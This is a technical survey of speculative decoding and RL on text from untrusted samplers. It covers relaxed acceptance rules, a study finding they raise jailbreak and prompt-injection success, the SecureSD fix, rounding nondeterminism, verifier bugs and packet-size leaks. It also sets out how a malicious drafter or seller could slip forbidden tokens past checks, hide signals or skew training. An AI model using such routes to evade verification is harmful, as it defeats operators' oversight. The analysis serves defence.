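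Some serving software offers relaxed acceptance rules. NVIDIA's *Pushing Latency Boundaries* describes one for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. SGLang's documentation page *Speculative Decoding* lists acceptance thresholds that an operator can lower from the default of 1.0 to "accept more aggressively".

Accepting more tokens does not always save time. In *Acceptance Is Not Speed*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested five relaxed rules in 360 combinations of models, rules and tasks. At the loosest settings, the rules produced 1.34 times as many tokens per target pass on average, but the answers became 1.54 times as long. In 114 combinations, the target model needed more passes than under exact decoding.

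### Three ways to relax the rule

Let a(x) be the probability of accepting a drafted token x, R the overall probability of rejection, and r the distribution of replacements. The output distribution is then

m(x) = q(x)a(x) + R · r(x).

Relaxed rules differ in their choice of a and r:

- **Multiplying.** Leviathan and colleagues proposed a lenience factor l between 0 and 1. The verifier accepts x with probability min(1, p(x)/(l·q(x))).
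- **Adding.** The verifier accepts x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x) + ε), where ε is a small constant.
- **Comparing distributions.** The verifier accepts any drafted token if the divergence between p and q at that position is below a threshold T, and otherwise draws from p. This is the rule of Holsman and colleagues.

The first two rules draw replacements from the same residual distribution as the exact rule. With the same p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and q = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) as before, and ε = 0.2, the verifier accepts every A and B, and accepts C with probability 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. Accepted drafts contribute (0.2, 0.3, 0.3). The verifier rejects with the remaining probability of 0.2 and replaces every rejected draft with A, so m = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3).

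The last column below gives the highest probability a malicious drafter could obtain for a token with one-in-a-million probability under p, assuming the verifier knows the true q.

| Rule | Acceptance rate | m | Highest m for a one-in-a-million token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.7 | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 1 in a million |
| Multiplying, l = 0.5 | 0.9 | (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 2 in a million |
| Adding, ε = 0.2 | 0.8 | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 20% |
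| Comparing, total variation distance below 0.4 | 1 | (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | about 40% |

Multiplying the draft model's probability by l before the acceptance test limits the maximum divergence, because no token can become more than 1/l times as likely as it is under the target model. Rare tokens stay rare, but with l = 0.1 the system may always comply with a harmful request if the target model starts to comply one time in ten. In an example by Leviathan and colleagues, that setting made generation 5 times faster, compared with 2.5 times for the exact rule. The limit also applies to each token separately, so even l = 0.5 permits up to 100 bits of divergence over 100 tokens.

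Adding ε to the acceptance probability limits only the total variation distance, to at most ε per token. The verifier accepts any drafted token with probability at least ε, even one the target model would never produce. Comparing distributions has the same weakness, because acceptance does not depend on which token was drafted. Holsman and colleagues bound the divergence over a whole answer by the threshold T times the number of drafted tokens in it, so their bound also loosens as answers get longer.

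Hao and Mou instead limit KL divergence. Their verifier treats the drafted token as if its target probability were p + √(2δp(1 − p)), capped at 1, where δ sets the limit. They tested δ = 0.75 and δ = 1 on mathematics, instruction-following and science questions, and accuracy mostly held up. With δ = 1, however, a drafter could raise a token's probability from one in a million to about 0.14%, and the probability of a harmful answer's first word from 10% to 52%.

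Capping the probability of tokens that the drafter proposes far too often also helps ordinary quality. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) tested this on programming problems with a 72-billion-parameter target and a 0.5-billion-parameter drafter. The capped version solved 75% to 76% of the problems at every setting. A version that blended p and q for those tokens solved only 50% to 66%, although it accepted more tokens per step. In the same analysis, accuracy losses were larger on harder tasks. The SpecCascade method lost 0.38 percentage points against a matched exact baseline on grade-school mathematics and 6.67 on a competition mathematics test.

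### Attacks succeed more often while ordinary scores hold up

Mathematics and programming tests cannot show whether a system still refuses harmful requests. In *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore tested relaxed acceptance rules on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse, and on prompt injections, which are unwanted instructions that divert a model from its task.

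They compared six relaxed methods, including the additive rule and the rule of Holsman and colleagues. Of the other four, BiLD relies on the drafter while the drafter is confident and rolls back tokens that are too unlikely under the target. SpecCascade chooses at each position whether to rely on the drafter or the target. FLy tolerates mismatches where the target is uncertain. MARS accepts the target's second-ranked token if its score is close to the top token's.

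In the main tests, Qwen3 0.6B drafted for Qwen3 8B, and Llama 3.2 1B drafted for Llama 3.1 8B. The security tests used 200 jailbreak prompts and 200 prompt injections, and another language model judged whether each attack succeeded. The utility tests used the 164 programming problems in HumanEval and 200 grade-school math problems from GSM8K.

Zhang and colleagues report a retention rate,

(system's score − drafter's score)/(target's score − drafter's score),

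which is 0 if the system does no better than the drafter and 1 if it matches the target. For example, Qwen3 8B resisted 89.5% of the jailbreak prompts and its drafter 19.5%, so a system that resists 74.2% has a retention of 0.78. The relaxed figures below average all six methods over settings from cautious to aggressive. Speed-ups are relative to the target model alone.

| Test | Model pair | Retention, exact | Retention, relaxed | Speed-up, exact | Speed-up, relaxed |
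|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Qwen | 1.02 | 0.78 | 1.05 | 1.54 |
| Jailbreaks | Llama | 0.91 | 0.68 | 1.33 | 1.74 |
| Prompt injections | Qwen | 0.92 | 0.70 | 1.06 | 1.44 |
| Prompt injections | Llama | 0.98 | 0.76 | 1.36 | 1.63 |
| HumanEval | Qwen | 0.95 | 0.87 | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| HumanEval | Llama | 0.93 | 0.81 | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| GSM8K | Qwen | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.81 | 1.82 |
| GSM8K | Llama | 0.98 | 0.92 | 1.76 | 1.85 |

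The retention figures for exact decoding should all be 1, because the main tests used temperature zero, at which the target always picks its most likely token and exact decoding should reproduce its text. Several are lower, including the Llama figure of 0.91 on jailbreaks, which means that about 16% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 8.5% against the target alone. Rounding differences could have changed some answers, and the judge may have been inconsistent, though that inconsistency cannot explain the shortfall on HumanEval. Exact decoding on the same test is therefore a fairer baseline for relaxed decoding than the target alone. Against that baseline, relaxing the rule lowers retention by 0.21 to 0.24 on the security tests and by 0.06 to 0.12 on the utility tests.

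The contrast between safety and accuracy is sharper in raw scores. For the Qwen pair, the jailbreak success rate rose from about 9% under exact decoding to 26% under relaxed decoding, while accuracy on GSM8K fell from 93% to 90%. For the Llama pair, the jailbreak success rate rose from 16% to 34%, and accuracy fell from 81% to 79%. Because accuracy fell so little, an operator who checked only GSM8K could miss the rise in jailbreaks.

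Most of the extra speed from relaxing the rule came on the attack prompts. On those prompts the small model usually complies and the large one usually refuses, so the exact rule probably rejects many drafts. It made the Qwen pair only 5% faster on jailbreaks. Relaxed rules were faster because they accepted drafts that differed from what the large model would have written. On the utility tests, where the two models' outputs already matched more often, relaxing the rule made generation at most 7% faster on average.

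The averages combine very different methods and settings. On jailbreaks with the Qwen pair, retention was 0.57 for SpecCascade and 0.99 for MARS. MARS was only 1.13 times as fast as the target there, but 1.86 times as fast on GSM8K. For several methods, utility stayed near its baseline until the system accepted about 70% of drafted tokens, whereas security often started to fall at about 30%.

### Why the first tokens matter

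Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the first few words of the answer. If those words begin to refuse or comply, the rest usually does the same. A mathematics solution depends more evenly on its steps.

They express this as a bound on how far relaxed decoding can change an average score between 0 and 1. Let d_t be the largest total variation distance between m and p at position t, after any beginning. Let I_t be the largest difference that the choice of token at position t can make to the expected score if the target model writes the rest. Changing the rule at one position at a time, as in the earlier argument about total variation distance, gives

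change in average score ≤ d₁I₁ + d₂I₂ + … + d_T I_T,

where T is now the length of the answer. Suppose the opening word can change the chance of a harmful answer from 5% to 90%, so that I₁ = 0.85. A distance of 0.1 at that position can then raise the chance by 8.5 percentage points. The same distance at a later position with I_t = 0.01 can raise it by only 0.1 points.

To estimate I_t, Zhang and colleagues took the target's most likely tokens at a position, had the target complete the answer several times from each, and compared the average scores. The sensitivity was concentrated in the early tokens on the security tests and spread more evenly on the utility tests. The distance between m and p was also largest near the start.

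Their method, SecureSD, applies the exact rule to the first L tokens of an answer and the relaxed rule to the rest. Varying L tests the explanation. With the Qwen pair, applying the exact rule to only the first token cut the average share of successful jailbreaks from 26% to 7%, and extending it to the first eight tokens made little further difference. If all positions mattered equally, a single token could not have such an effect, because an answer contains far too many of them.

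The Llama results suggest that the first few tokens matter, not just the first one. One strict token reduced successful jailbreaks only from 34% to 31%, whereas four reduced them to 8%, about the same as for the target alone. For this pair, Zhang and colleagues also found that the distance between m and p fell more slowly over the first positions. Prompt injections also required a longer strict opening. For the Qwen pair, retention rose from 0.70 to 0.81 with one strict token and to 0.91 with four. For the Llama pair, it reached only 0.90 with four and did not improve with eight, compared with 0.98 under exact decoding. Applying strict checks only at a few later positions would test the explanation more directly, because it would separate the effect of checking early from the effect of checking at all.

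### What strict early verification restores

Zhang and colleagues report that SecureSD reduced attack success by up to 92.4%, while keeping 99.8% of the speed-up and at least 98.4% of the utility of existing relaxed methods. With the default of one strict token, however, successful jailbreaks fell by an average of about 73% for the Qwen pair and only 10% for the Llama pair. Four strict tokens raised the Llama reduction to about 76% with almost no loss of speed, so an operator has little reason to use just one without testing it.

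The method also raised retention with larger target models, though unevenly. With Llama 3.3 70B, retention on prompt injections rose from 0.51 to 0.96, but retention on jailbreaks rose only from 0.57 to 0.69. With Qwen3 32B, retention on jailbreaks rose from 0.73 to 0.97, while the speed-up fell from 1.99 to 1.75. On AgentDojo, which tests prompt injection in longer tasks with tools, average retention for the smaller Qwen pair rose from 0.70 to 0.81.

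An attacker who knows about the strict opening could try to delay the harmful part of the answer. Zhang and colleagues tested 200 prompt injections designed to do this against a strict opening of 12 tokens. SecureSD raised the share of failed attacks from 41.5% to 60.5% for the Qwen pair and from 36% to 55% for the Llama pair. When the target models ran alone, 62.5% and 58% of the attacks failed, respectively. A strict opening can evidently keep later text closer to the target's, at least when the drafter is an ordinary small model.

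SecureSD restores an exact guarantee only for the first L tokens. Their joint distribution is the same as under p for every drafter, provided the verifier knows the true q and uses unpredictable random numbers. If the first L tokens determine whether an answer opens with a refusal, the probability of that opening is also unchanged. From token L + 1 onward, only the limits of the relaxed rule apply. The bound on the average score does not help much there, because 500 later positions with d_t = 0.1 and I_t = 0.01 permit a change of 50 percentage points.

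This matters more with a malicious drafter than with the honest but weak drafters in these experiments. A malicious drafter could behave well for the first L tokens and then propose the same forbidden token at every position. Under the additive rule with ε = 0.2, the verifier would have about an 89% chance of accepting that token at least once in ten positions, even if the target model would never produce it.

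NVIDIA's rule for DeepSeek-R1 relaxes acceptance while the model is thinking and returns to strict acceptance for the final answer. During thinking, the verifier accepts a drafted token if it is among the target's top few choices and its probability is within a set margin of the most likely token's. An exact rule for the answer gives it the correct distribution given the thinking text, but that text does not follow the target's distribution p. If relaxed acceptance shifts the thinking text toward compliance, the final answer can become more likely to comply too.

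## Numerical noise, timing and faults in deployed speculative decoding

The proof that speculative decoding is exact assumes that the target model is a fixed function, which always gives the same probabilities for the same text. A model on a real server only approximates such a function, because its probabilities also depend on how the server arranges the arithmetic, which speculative decoding changes.

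### Why a served model is not a fixed function

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example: adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, but subtracting first gives 0.1. Language models add thousands of products for every token score, mostly in low-precision formats. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, a score between 16 and 32 can change only in steps of 0.125.

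The order in which GPU programs add numbers depends on the size of the job, which depends on how many requests the server processes together. One user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is, even at temperature zero. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt through a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave 80 different answers.

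Speculative decoding adds its own numerical variation, because a verification pass processes several positions at once, while ordinary decoding processes only one. The pass also writes its results into the key-value cache, which the model reads when it computes every later token. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) traces differences between cached and uncached generation to rounding errors that enter the cache at each step and build up across layers and positions.

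The acceptance rule still samples exactly from whatever probabilities a pass produces, but these may differ from the ones the target would compute alone. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) found that processing the last five tokens together instead of one at a time shifted scores by up to about 0.1. If no score moves by more than 0.1, no probability changes by more than a factor of e^0.2, or 1.22, which limits the maximum divergence to 0.29 bits per token. Over 500 tokens, the limit grows to 144 bits, which excludes almost nothing. Real rounding errors are unlikely to all go in the same direction, but the exactness proof does not rule that out.

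### How often the text changes

In *Vega-Fafnir*, Khan and Navin Kumar R (2026) measured the effect with Qwen3-0.6B at temperature zero. When the model verified four guesses per pass, 60% of 150 answers differed from those of ordinary decoding within 128 tokens. Repeating ordinary decoding gave the same text on all 60 prompts they checked, so the differences came from the verification.

The texts first diverged only where the two leading tokens were almost tied. The largest gap between their scores, including in tests with padded and batched prompts, was 0.375, which makes the first token about 1.45 times as likely as the second. In all 52 multiple-choice answers where the wording changed and both versions named an option, they named the same one. Ordinary decoding was no more accurate than the verification pass. It disagreed with a 32-bit calculation at 34 of 5,380 positions, compared with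 24 for the verification pass.

Higher numerical precision reduces the differences between speculative and ordinary decoding. In *Evaluating Losslessness in Speculative Decoding Under Finite-Precision Inference*, Koziev, Sinev and Oseledets (2026) tested Orthrus, which adds a drafting component to the target model, on 1,190 prompts. Its text matched ordinary decoding on 45% of prompts in bfloat16, 87% in FP16 (a 16-bit format with finer steps) and 100% in 32-bit arithmetic. In bfloat16, the share was 88% for English grammar correction but only 11% for English poetry, where more continuations are plausible. Scores on standard tasks did not fall systematically.

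Recomputing doubtful tokens is not enough to solve the problem. Khan and Navin Kumar R had the target model recompute a token on its own whenever the top two scores were close, but 58 of 100 answers still differed, compared with 61 without recomputation. The recomputation read cache entries that earlier verification passes had written. Rebuilding those entries one token at a time removed every difference but took 7.2 target passes per token, compared with one for ordinary decoding.

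Giving every pass the same width and filling unused positions with dummy tokens takes much less computation. With a width of five, Khan and Navin Kumar R got identical answers with and without drafts on all 100 prompts, at 0.75 passes per token. Both versions differed from one-token-per-pass decoding on 66 prompts, so the operator has to define the reference as the fixed-width model. That is acceptable when the aim is to limit an untrusted drafter, because the drafts no longer affect the rounding.

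On a busy server, the operator also needs batch-invariant kernels, which are GPU programs that add numbers in the same order for every batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode that uses them. *LLM-42* (2026) puts the overhead of batch-invariant kernels at up to 56%. It proposes generating text quickly, rechecking it with a fixed order of additions, and rolling back any tokens that differ.

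### A draft model that changes an agent's success rate

These experiments used small models and short answers. Agents can work for hundreds of turns, and a small error in an early decision may affect everything that follows. *Adversarial Speculative Reasoning Improves Long Horizon Agents* (Luo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the choice of draft model can change how often such agents succeed.

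They first ran the same verification pass four times on the same text and cache, and compared the log probabilities of the leading tokens. They served GLM-5.3 with 4-bit weights, an 8-bit cache and blocks of eight positions. At the first position, the repeats differed by an average of 0.473 nats, a factor of about 1.6 in probability. Single-token decoding was equally noisy. The noise grew by about 4% of its initial level per position. The share of tokens that shifted by more than 2 nats, a factor of 7.4, rose from 3.2% at the first position to 6.2% at the last. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had about half as much noise, but it grew at the same relative rate.

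Luo and colleagues attribute the growth to later positions reading results that the same pass has just computed for earlier ones. This does not explain why identical passes differ at all. Thinking Machines Lab found that a model's forward pass gives the same result when the inputs and batch are the same, and the repeated runs of Khan and Navin Kumar R are consistent with this. Something in the setup of Luo and colleagues must vary between runs, so the size of the noise may be specific to that setup.

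The effect on later text was small. On 96 tasks, GLM-5.3 scored the rest of the recorded work after a long passage of reasoning had been written into its cache, either through verification or one token at a time. At 51 to 70 turns after the passage, score shifts of more than 4 nats were 16% more frequent with verification, but the 95% interval ran from 2% fewer to 36% more. Shifts of up to 2 nats were equally common with both methods.

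A draft model can influence which tokens are processed at noisier positions. After a rejection, the replacement token enters the cache from the first and least noisy position of a new block. Luo and colleagues trained draft models to provoke rejections at important decisions, without changing the target models or the acceptance rule. The draft for GLM-5.3 learned to propose reasoning based on caution, convenience or guesses about what hidden tests require, where the target might reason from the specification or from evidence. The draft for DeepSeek learned to propose moving on without running a test.

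DeepSWE has 113 software tasks, and in NL2Repo-Bench an agent must write a whole library from a description. Each figure is the average of five runs.

| Target and benchmark | Original draft | Retrained draft | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3, DeepSWE | 60.6% | 67.6% | 7.0 (2.6 to 11.4) |
| DeepSeek, DeepSWE | 67.8% | 71.8% | 4.0 (−1.3 to 7.3) |
| DeepSeek, NL2Repo-Bench | 65.0% | 66.4% | 1.4 (0.4 to 2.4) |

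### How strong the evidence is

The GLM-5.3 gain is unlikely to be chance. DeepSeek's result on DeepSWE is weaker because the interval includes zero. The interval's midpoint is 3.0, not 4.0, which suggests an error or an asymmetric method of calculation.

Two controls suggest that what the draft is trained on matters. When Luo and colleagues trained drafts to agree with the target's better choices at the same decisions, success on DeepSWE fell to 55.7% for GLM-5.3 and 66.4% for DeepSeek. In 27 DeepSeek runs with drafts trained on three other preferences, success averaged 67.5%, so retraining alone did not help. However, only one of the four preferences worked. Its advantage over the other three had a p-value of 0.018, which a standard correction for four attempts would raise to about 0.07.

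Luo and colleagues did not run DeepSWE with speculation switched off, which would have been the most informative comparison. Ordinary decoding computes every token at the low-noise first position, so if lower noise explains the gain, ordinary decoding should do at least as well as speculative decoding with the retrained draft.

The proposed mechanism also looks small relative to the effect. GLM-5.3 accepted an estimated 2.28 guesses per block both before and after the retraining. This average could hide extra rejections at rare decisions, but it implies most tokens already came from the first few positions, where the noise is within about 10% of its minimum.

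A fault in the verifier could produce the same pattern. If the software slightly underweighted drafted tokens, the target would make good choices more often with a draft that proposed bad ones, and less often with a draft that proposed good ones. Luo and colleagues rely on the exactness proof to conclude that the output distribution did not change. They could test this directly by counting how often the target made each kind of choice with each draft. They could also repeat the experiment with deterministic arithmetic, which should eliminate the gain if noise is the cause.

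The explanation is therefore still a hypothesis. If it is correct, a draft model can affect what an agent achieves even though the acceptance rule is exact in theory.

### Whether a hostile drafter could use the same route

Luo and colleagues designed their method to help the target, so the effect of a hostile drafter has to be inferred. The closest evidence is their reversed control, which lowered GLM-5.3's result by 4.9 percentage points. A hostile drafter could plausibly make an agent less reliable by agreeing with it at important decisions. Monitoring the acceptance rate would not reveal this, because a high rate normally indicates a good drafter.

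Steering the target toward a chosen rare output looks much harder. The drafter can influence how much noise a token gets, but not the direction of that noise. Raising a token's probability from one in a million to 1% takes a shift of 9.2 nats, and even at GLM-5.3's noisiest position only 2.1% of tokens moved by more than 3 nats. A drafter that could predict the rounding might influence choices between nearly tied tokens, perhaps enough to hide a signal in the text. Fixed-width passes with deterministic arithmetic should prevent both, because the target's probabilities would no longer depend on the drafts.

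### Faults that break the rule

A programming error can corrupt output far more than rounding does. *Correctness Forensics for Batch Speculative Decoding* (Zhang, Dey and colleagues, 2025) examined software that runs speculative decoding on several requests at once. The number of accepted guesses per round differs between requests, so the software has to keep its token positions and cache entries aligned. Two published implementations, BSP and DSD, failed to do this, and at temperature zero at most 3.5% of their answers matched ordinary decoding. Their output included endlessly repeated words and unknown-word symbols, although their reported speeds were competitive.

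Two of the errors would give an untrusted draft model direct influence over the output. DSD drew the extra token at the end of a round from the draft model instead of the target, so that token followed the draft's distribution q. BSP left rejected tokens in the cache, where the target could read them while computing later tokens. Both errors occurred even with a single request.

The corrected implementations matched ordinary decoding on 90.8% to 97.3% of answers. A test with vLLM suggests that the remaining differences are probably due to rounding. On an H100 GPU with batch-invariant kernels, all 80 answers from batched speculative decoding matched. Without those kernels, 62 matched, close to the 66 for batched decoding without speculation. On an A100, only 56 matched with the batch-invariant setting on and 63 with it off, so operators need to test the setting on their own hardware.

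Ordinary quality checks can miss a serious fault. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug at Anthropic that prevented the most likely tokens from appearing and went unnoticed for weeks. In *SpecPilot*, Li, Chai and colleagues (2026) deliberately added 2 to the score of every seventh token in the vocabulary once an answer passed 2,048 tokens. This multiplied the odds of each of those tokens against the rest by 7.4, but task accuracy did not change measurably.

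### What packet sizes reveal

The exactness proof covers the text of an answer, but not how it arrives. Many services send text to the user as they generate it. A round with more accepted guesses produces more tokens at once and therefore a larger packet, and encryption does not hide the packet's size.

Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, tested whether an eavesdropper could tell which of 50 known medical questions a user had asked. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time. At temperature 0.3, an eavesdropper using packet sizes identified the question 77.6% of the time on a remote vLLM server, and 91.6% to 100% of the time with three other systems. At temperature 1.0, accuracy fell to 24% on vLLM but stayed at 99.6% for REST, a system that drafts by looking up stored text. Using packet timing alone, accuracy on vLLM was at most 14.4%, since network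 delays obscure the timing. When the eavesdropper had prepared with differently worded versions of the questions, the highest accuracy for each of the three other systems was between 19% and 40%.

The available remedies use bandwidth or delay the text:

| Remedy | Effect on identification | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Padding every packet to 1,024 bytes | Falls to chance, 2% | 230 times as much payload |
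| Random padding of up to 48 bytes | Near chance for two systems; 100% to 27% for REST | Up to 8.7 times as much payload |
| Combining 20 rounds per packet | About 10% for two systems; 100% to 52% for REST | Text appears in larger, later portions |

REST has a second leak, because every correct guess must occur in its stored text. Wei and colleagues recovered about 200,000 different sequences in three hours by observing which guesses were correct. They recommend storing only public text.

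A hostile draft model might also leak a conversation on purpose by making its accuracy depend on private text it has read. This is again an inference. Padding packets to a fixed size would hide how many accepted tokens each one contains, but not differences in timing.

### Testing a deployed system

The simplest test is to run the same prompts at temperature zero with and without speculation and compare the outputs. This requires deterministic arithmetic, because otherwise rounding differences can make a correct system fail. If a fault changes a fraction f of answers, a test on n random prompts misses it with probability (1 − f)^n.

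| Share of answers affected | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of at least one mismatch |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |

Eighty matching answers are therefore compatible with a fault in up to about 4% of answers. The 1,190 matches that Koziev and colleagues found in 32-bit arithmetic reduce this upper limit to 0.25%.

If the arithmetic varies, the operator can check whether mismatches occur only at near ties. Li and colleagues feed a system's answers back through the target model and count as mismatches the tokens that were not its top choice. In the original system, 0.72% of tokens were mismatches, almost all at near ties. A modified system fails if its mismatch rate is more than 0.5 percentage points higher, with 95% confidence, or if it has significantly more large mismatches that an audit cannot explain. The second rule is needed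 for rare faults because a fault that alters one token in 250 adds only 0.4 points, which the first rule would not reliably catch even in an unlimited sample.

When decoding uses random sampling, a test has to compare distributions. *Lossless but Not Free* compares token frequencies in about 9,200 tokens from each method and reports no detectable difference. At that sample size, a token that normally makes up 1% of the text would have to rise to about 1.4% for a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, even if all tokens were independent. Overall frequencies also cannot show whether words appear in the wrong places. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) instead compares samples of whole answers, which an outside auditor can collect without access to the model's probabilities.

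Tests are more sensitive when the tester and the server use the same random numbers. Karvonen and colleagues recompute each token with the server's Gumbel noise, and more than 98% of tokens match if the server is working correctly. Their method detected 4-bit compression of a model almost perfectly within 300 tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, it detected smaller changes, such as an 8-bit cache, within a few thousand tokens. With Qwen3-30B on mixed GPU types, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 was harder to distinguish from normal variation. The method suits the shared-Gumbel acceptance rule, under which the text does not depend on the draft model.

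These sample sizes assume that the test prompts resemble the prompts that trigger the fault. If a fault appears only after a particular phrase, even millions of tests without that phrase will miss it. So the operator also has to inspect the code, especially to confirm that it takes the extra token from the target model and removes rejected tokens from the cache.

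## Reinforcement learning on text from untrusted machines

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own answers. The model writes several answers to a task, a grader scores them, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make better answers more likely. Writing the answers takes most of the computing power, 80% to 84% of the GPUs in recent large training runs according to *Gumbel Substitution* (Fanucci and El Hassani, 2026). A trainer could therefore save money by buying answers from anyone with a spare GPU. Fanucci and El Hassani run a network called Reliquary, where independent sellers generate answers and earn money for each token that passes a check.

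The trainer cannot see what hardware a seller uses, what numerical precision it computes with, or which version of the model it has loaded. Here p is the distribution of the latest version of the model in training, and q is the distribution of the seller's text. Even if the seller is honest, q differs from p when the seller uses an older version or stores the weights in 8 bits instead of 16. The text is used for training instead of being sent to a user, so m is now the distribution of the training tokens.

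### The pull toward the seller's model

The basic training method raises the log probability of every token in an answer in proportion to the answer's reward. Raising the log probability of a token x changes the score of x in proportion to 1 − p(x) and the score of every other token v in proportion to −p(v), where p is the model's probability for the token. If x is drawn from a distribution q and every answer earns a reward of 1, the average change in the score of each token v is proportional to q(v) − p(v).

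If every answer gets the same reward, the model should learn nothing from it, and the average change is zero when the tokens come from p. But with the earlier p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and q = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), tokens from q change the scores of A, B and C by −0.3, 0 and +0.3 on average, so the model becomes more likely to produce C only because the seller produces it often.

Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, call this pull "drift". They split the average update into drift, which is the average reward times the push toward q, and a covariance between token and reward, which carries the useful signal. The seller's copy comes from the model in training, so each update also moves q. The error can therefore grow, whereas drift toward a fixed q would stop once the model matched it.

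Trainers usually subtract the average reward of all answers to the same prompt from each answer's reward. This reduces drift but does not remove it, because the expected reward after a particular beginning still differs from the average. If the beginning contains a mistake, for example, the expected reward is below average, so drift pushes the model away from q.

The usual corrections require q. Importance sampling multiplies each token's update by p(x)/q(x), which restores the average under p. Marek and Ryabinin instead subtract the average update under q, which they estimate from the sampler's 128 most likely tokens. Both methods suit a trainer who owns the machines, but a seller can report any q(x). Suppose a token has p(x) = 0.2 and a true q(x) of 0.5, so its correct weight is 0.4. A seller who reports q(x) = 0.04 raises the weight to 5, which is 12.5 times the correct value and still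 within the limits of the version of importance sampling that Fanucci and El Hassani tested. The trainer cannot recompute q without knowing the seller's model version and exact arithmetic.

### Gumbel substitution

Fanucci and El Hassani avoid the seller's probabilities altogether. Like drafter-invariant speculative decoding, their method uses the Gumbel-max trick. It works as follows:

1. For each new version of the model, the trainer's server draws a secret number and publishes its hash, a short fingerprint that commits the server to the number without revealing it.
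2. When a seller takes a job, the server hashes the secret together with the prompt and model version, and sends the result to the seller. This fixes the noise for every vocabulary token at every position of every answer.
3. At each position, the seller adds the noise to its own model's scores and writes the token with the highest total, y.
4. The trainer runs the finished text through the latest model, adds the same noise to that model's scores, and finds the token with the highest total, v*.
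5. The trainer keeps the seller's text as context but trains on v* instead of y.

The loss at each position is −Â log p(v* | h), where h is the seller's text before that position. The advantage Â is the answer's reward minus the mean reward of 16 answers to the same prompt, with the difference divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. The server grades the answers itself, so the seller reports neither probabilities nor rewards.

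In the earlier example of shared Gumbel noise, the random numbers (0.6, 0.7, 0.5) led to A under p and B under q. Here the seller would write B, which would stay in the text, but the trainer would adjust the probability of A.

The server pays only for tokens that match the trainer's pick. It also excludes an answer from training if fewer than 90% of its uncertain positions match, meaning positions where no token has a probability of 99% or more. In the lab, sellers with 4-bit weights matched at about 85% of these positions, so they would fail. Sellers with 8-bit weights matched at 96% to 97% and would pass, but they would not be paid for mismatched tokens.

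### Why the average pull is zero

The proof assumes that the text h before a position is independent of the noise at that position. This holds if the seller writes the text in order and uses each position's noise only when writing at that position.

Given h, the noise then still has its original distribution, so v* is an exact draw from p. For any weight c that is also independent of this noise, the average update is

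E[c ∇log p(v* | h)] = c Σ p(v | h) ∇log p(v | h) = c ∇Σ p(v | h) = c ∇1 = 0.

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights, and the second step uses the identity p ∇log p = ∇p. Neither q nor y appears in the calculation, so the result holds for any hardware, precision or model version. In the three-token example, the average change in each score is now p(v) − p(v) = 0 instead of q(v) − p(v).

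Fanucci and El Hassani checked this on a 9-billion-parameter model with fixed weights. Drift was at least 170 to 4,800 times as large without correction as with substitution, depending on the mismatch. They used an earlier method of drawing tokens for this test, but the same proof applies to it.

The deployed system still pulls the model slightly, because it picks v* with 32-bit final scores but computes the gradient with 16-bit ones. The two resulting distributions differ by about 0.5% of probability mass per position on average. The pull is toward a more precise version of the model itself, not toward the seller's model.

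### What the seller still controls

The proof covers only weights that do not depend on the noise, but a real advantage does depend on it, because the noise affects y and y affects the rest of the answer. If y and v* differ, the trainer credits v* with a reward that resulted partly from y. For example, if y is B and leads to a correct solution, while v* is A and would have failed, the trainer makes A more likely.

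Fanucci and El Hassani measured how much these disagreements affect reward by generating several continuations from each pick at 1,000 positions in mathematics answers where the picks differed. The expected rewards differed by 0.096 on average, compared with 0.103 at 1,000 control positions with similar uncertainty. Natural disagreements do not seem to cluster at decisive points, at least in mathematics, but a malicious seller could choose to disagree at exactly those points.

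The seller's model also determines which beginnings the trainer sees. Substitution makes v* follow p after each beginning, but the beginnings and the rewards follow q. A seller can deliberately deviate at up to 10% of uncertain positions and lose only the pay for those tokens. A further check limits these deviations by rejecting answers in which any token's total is more than 8 nats below the trainer's best.

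A more serious problem is that the seller can compute the noise for the whole answer in advance. Suppose the seller wants the trainer to pick C at an important decision, where C has probability 0.2 under p. If the noise at that position would not produce C, the seller can add a filler word to move the decision to the next position, which has different noise. If the filler does not change p, two chances raise the probability of C from 0.2 to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, and five raise it to 0.67. Each v* is still the correct pick for its noise, but it no longer follows p, because the seller used the noise to choose the text before it.

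The server could prevent this by revealing the noise for each position only after the seller has committed to the earlier text. That would require the server and seller to exchange messages for every token, whereas Reliquary lets sellers work independently and deliver finished answers. Fanucci and El Hassani leave this problem open.

### Dropping answers after seeing them

A seller can also distort the distribution without changing a single token. Suppose it draws answers honestly from p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) but withholds half of the As. Out of 100 draws, it delivers 25 As, 30 Bs and 20 Cs:

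| Answer | Drawn | Delivered | Share of deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 25 | 33% |
| B | 30 | 30 | 40% |
| C | 20 | 20 | 27% |

The delivered answers as a group do not follow p, even though each one is a draw from p and would pass any check of how the seller generated it. If the seller withheld every A and B, the trainer would receive only Cs.

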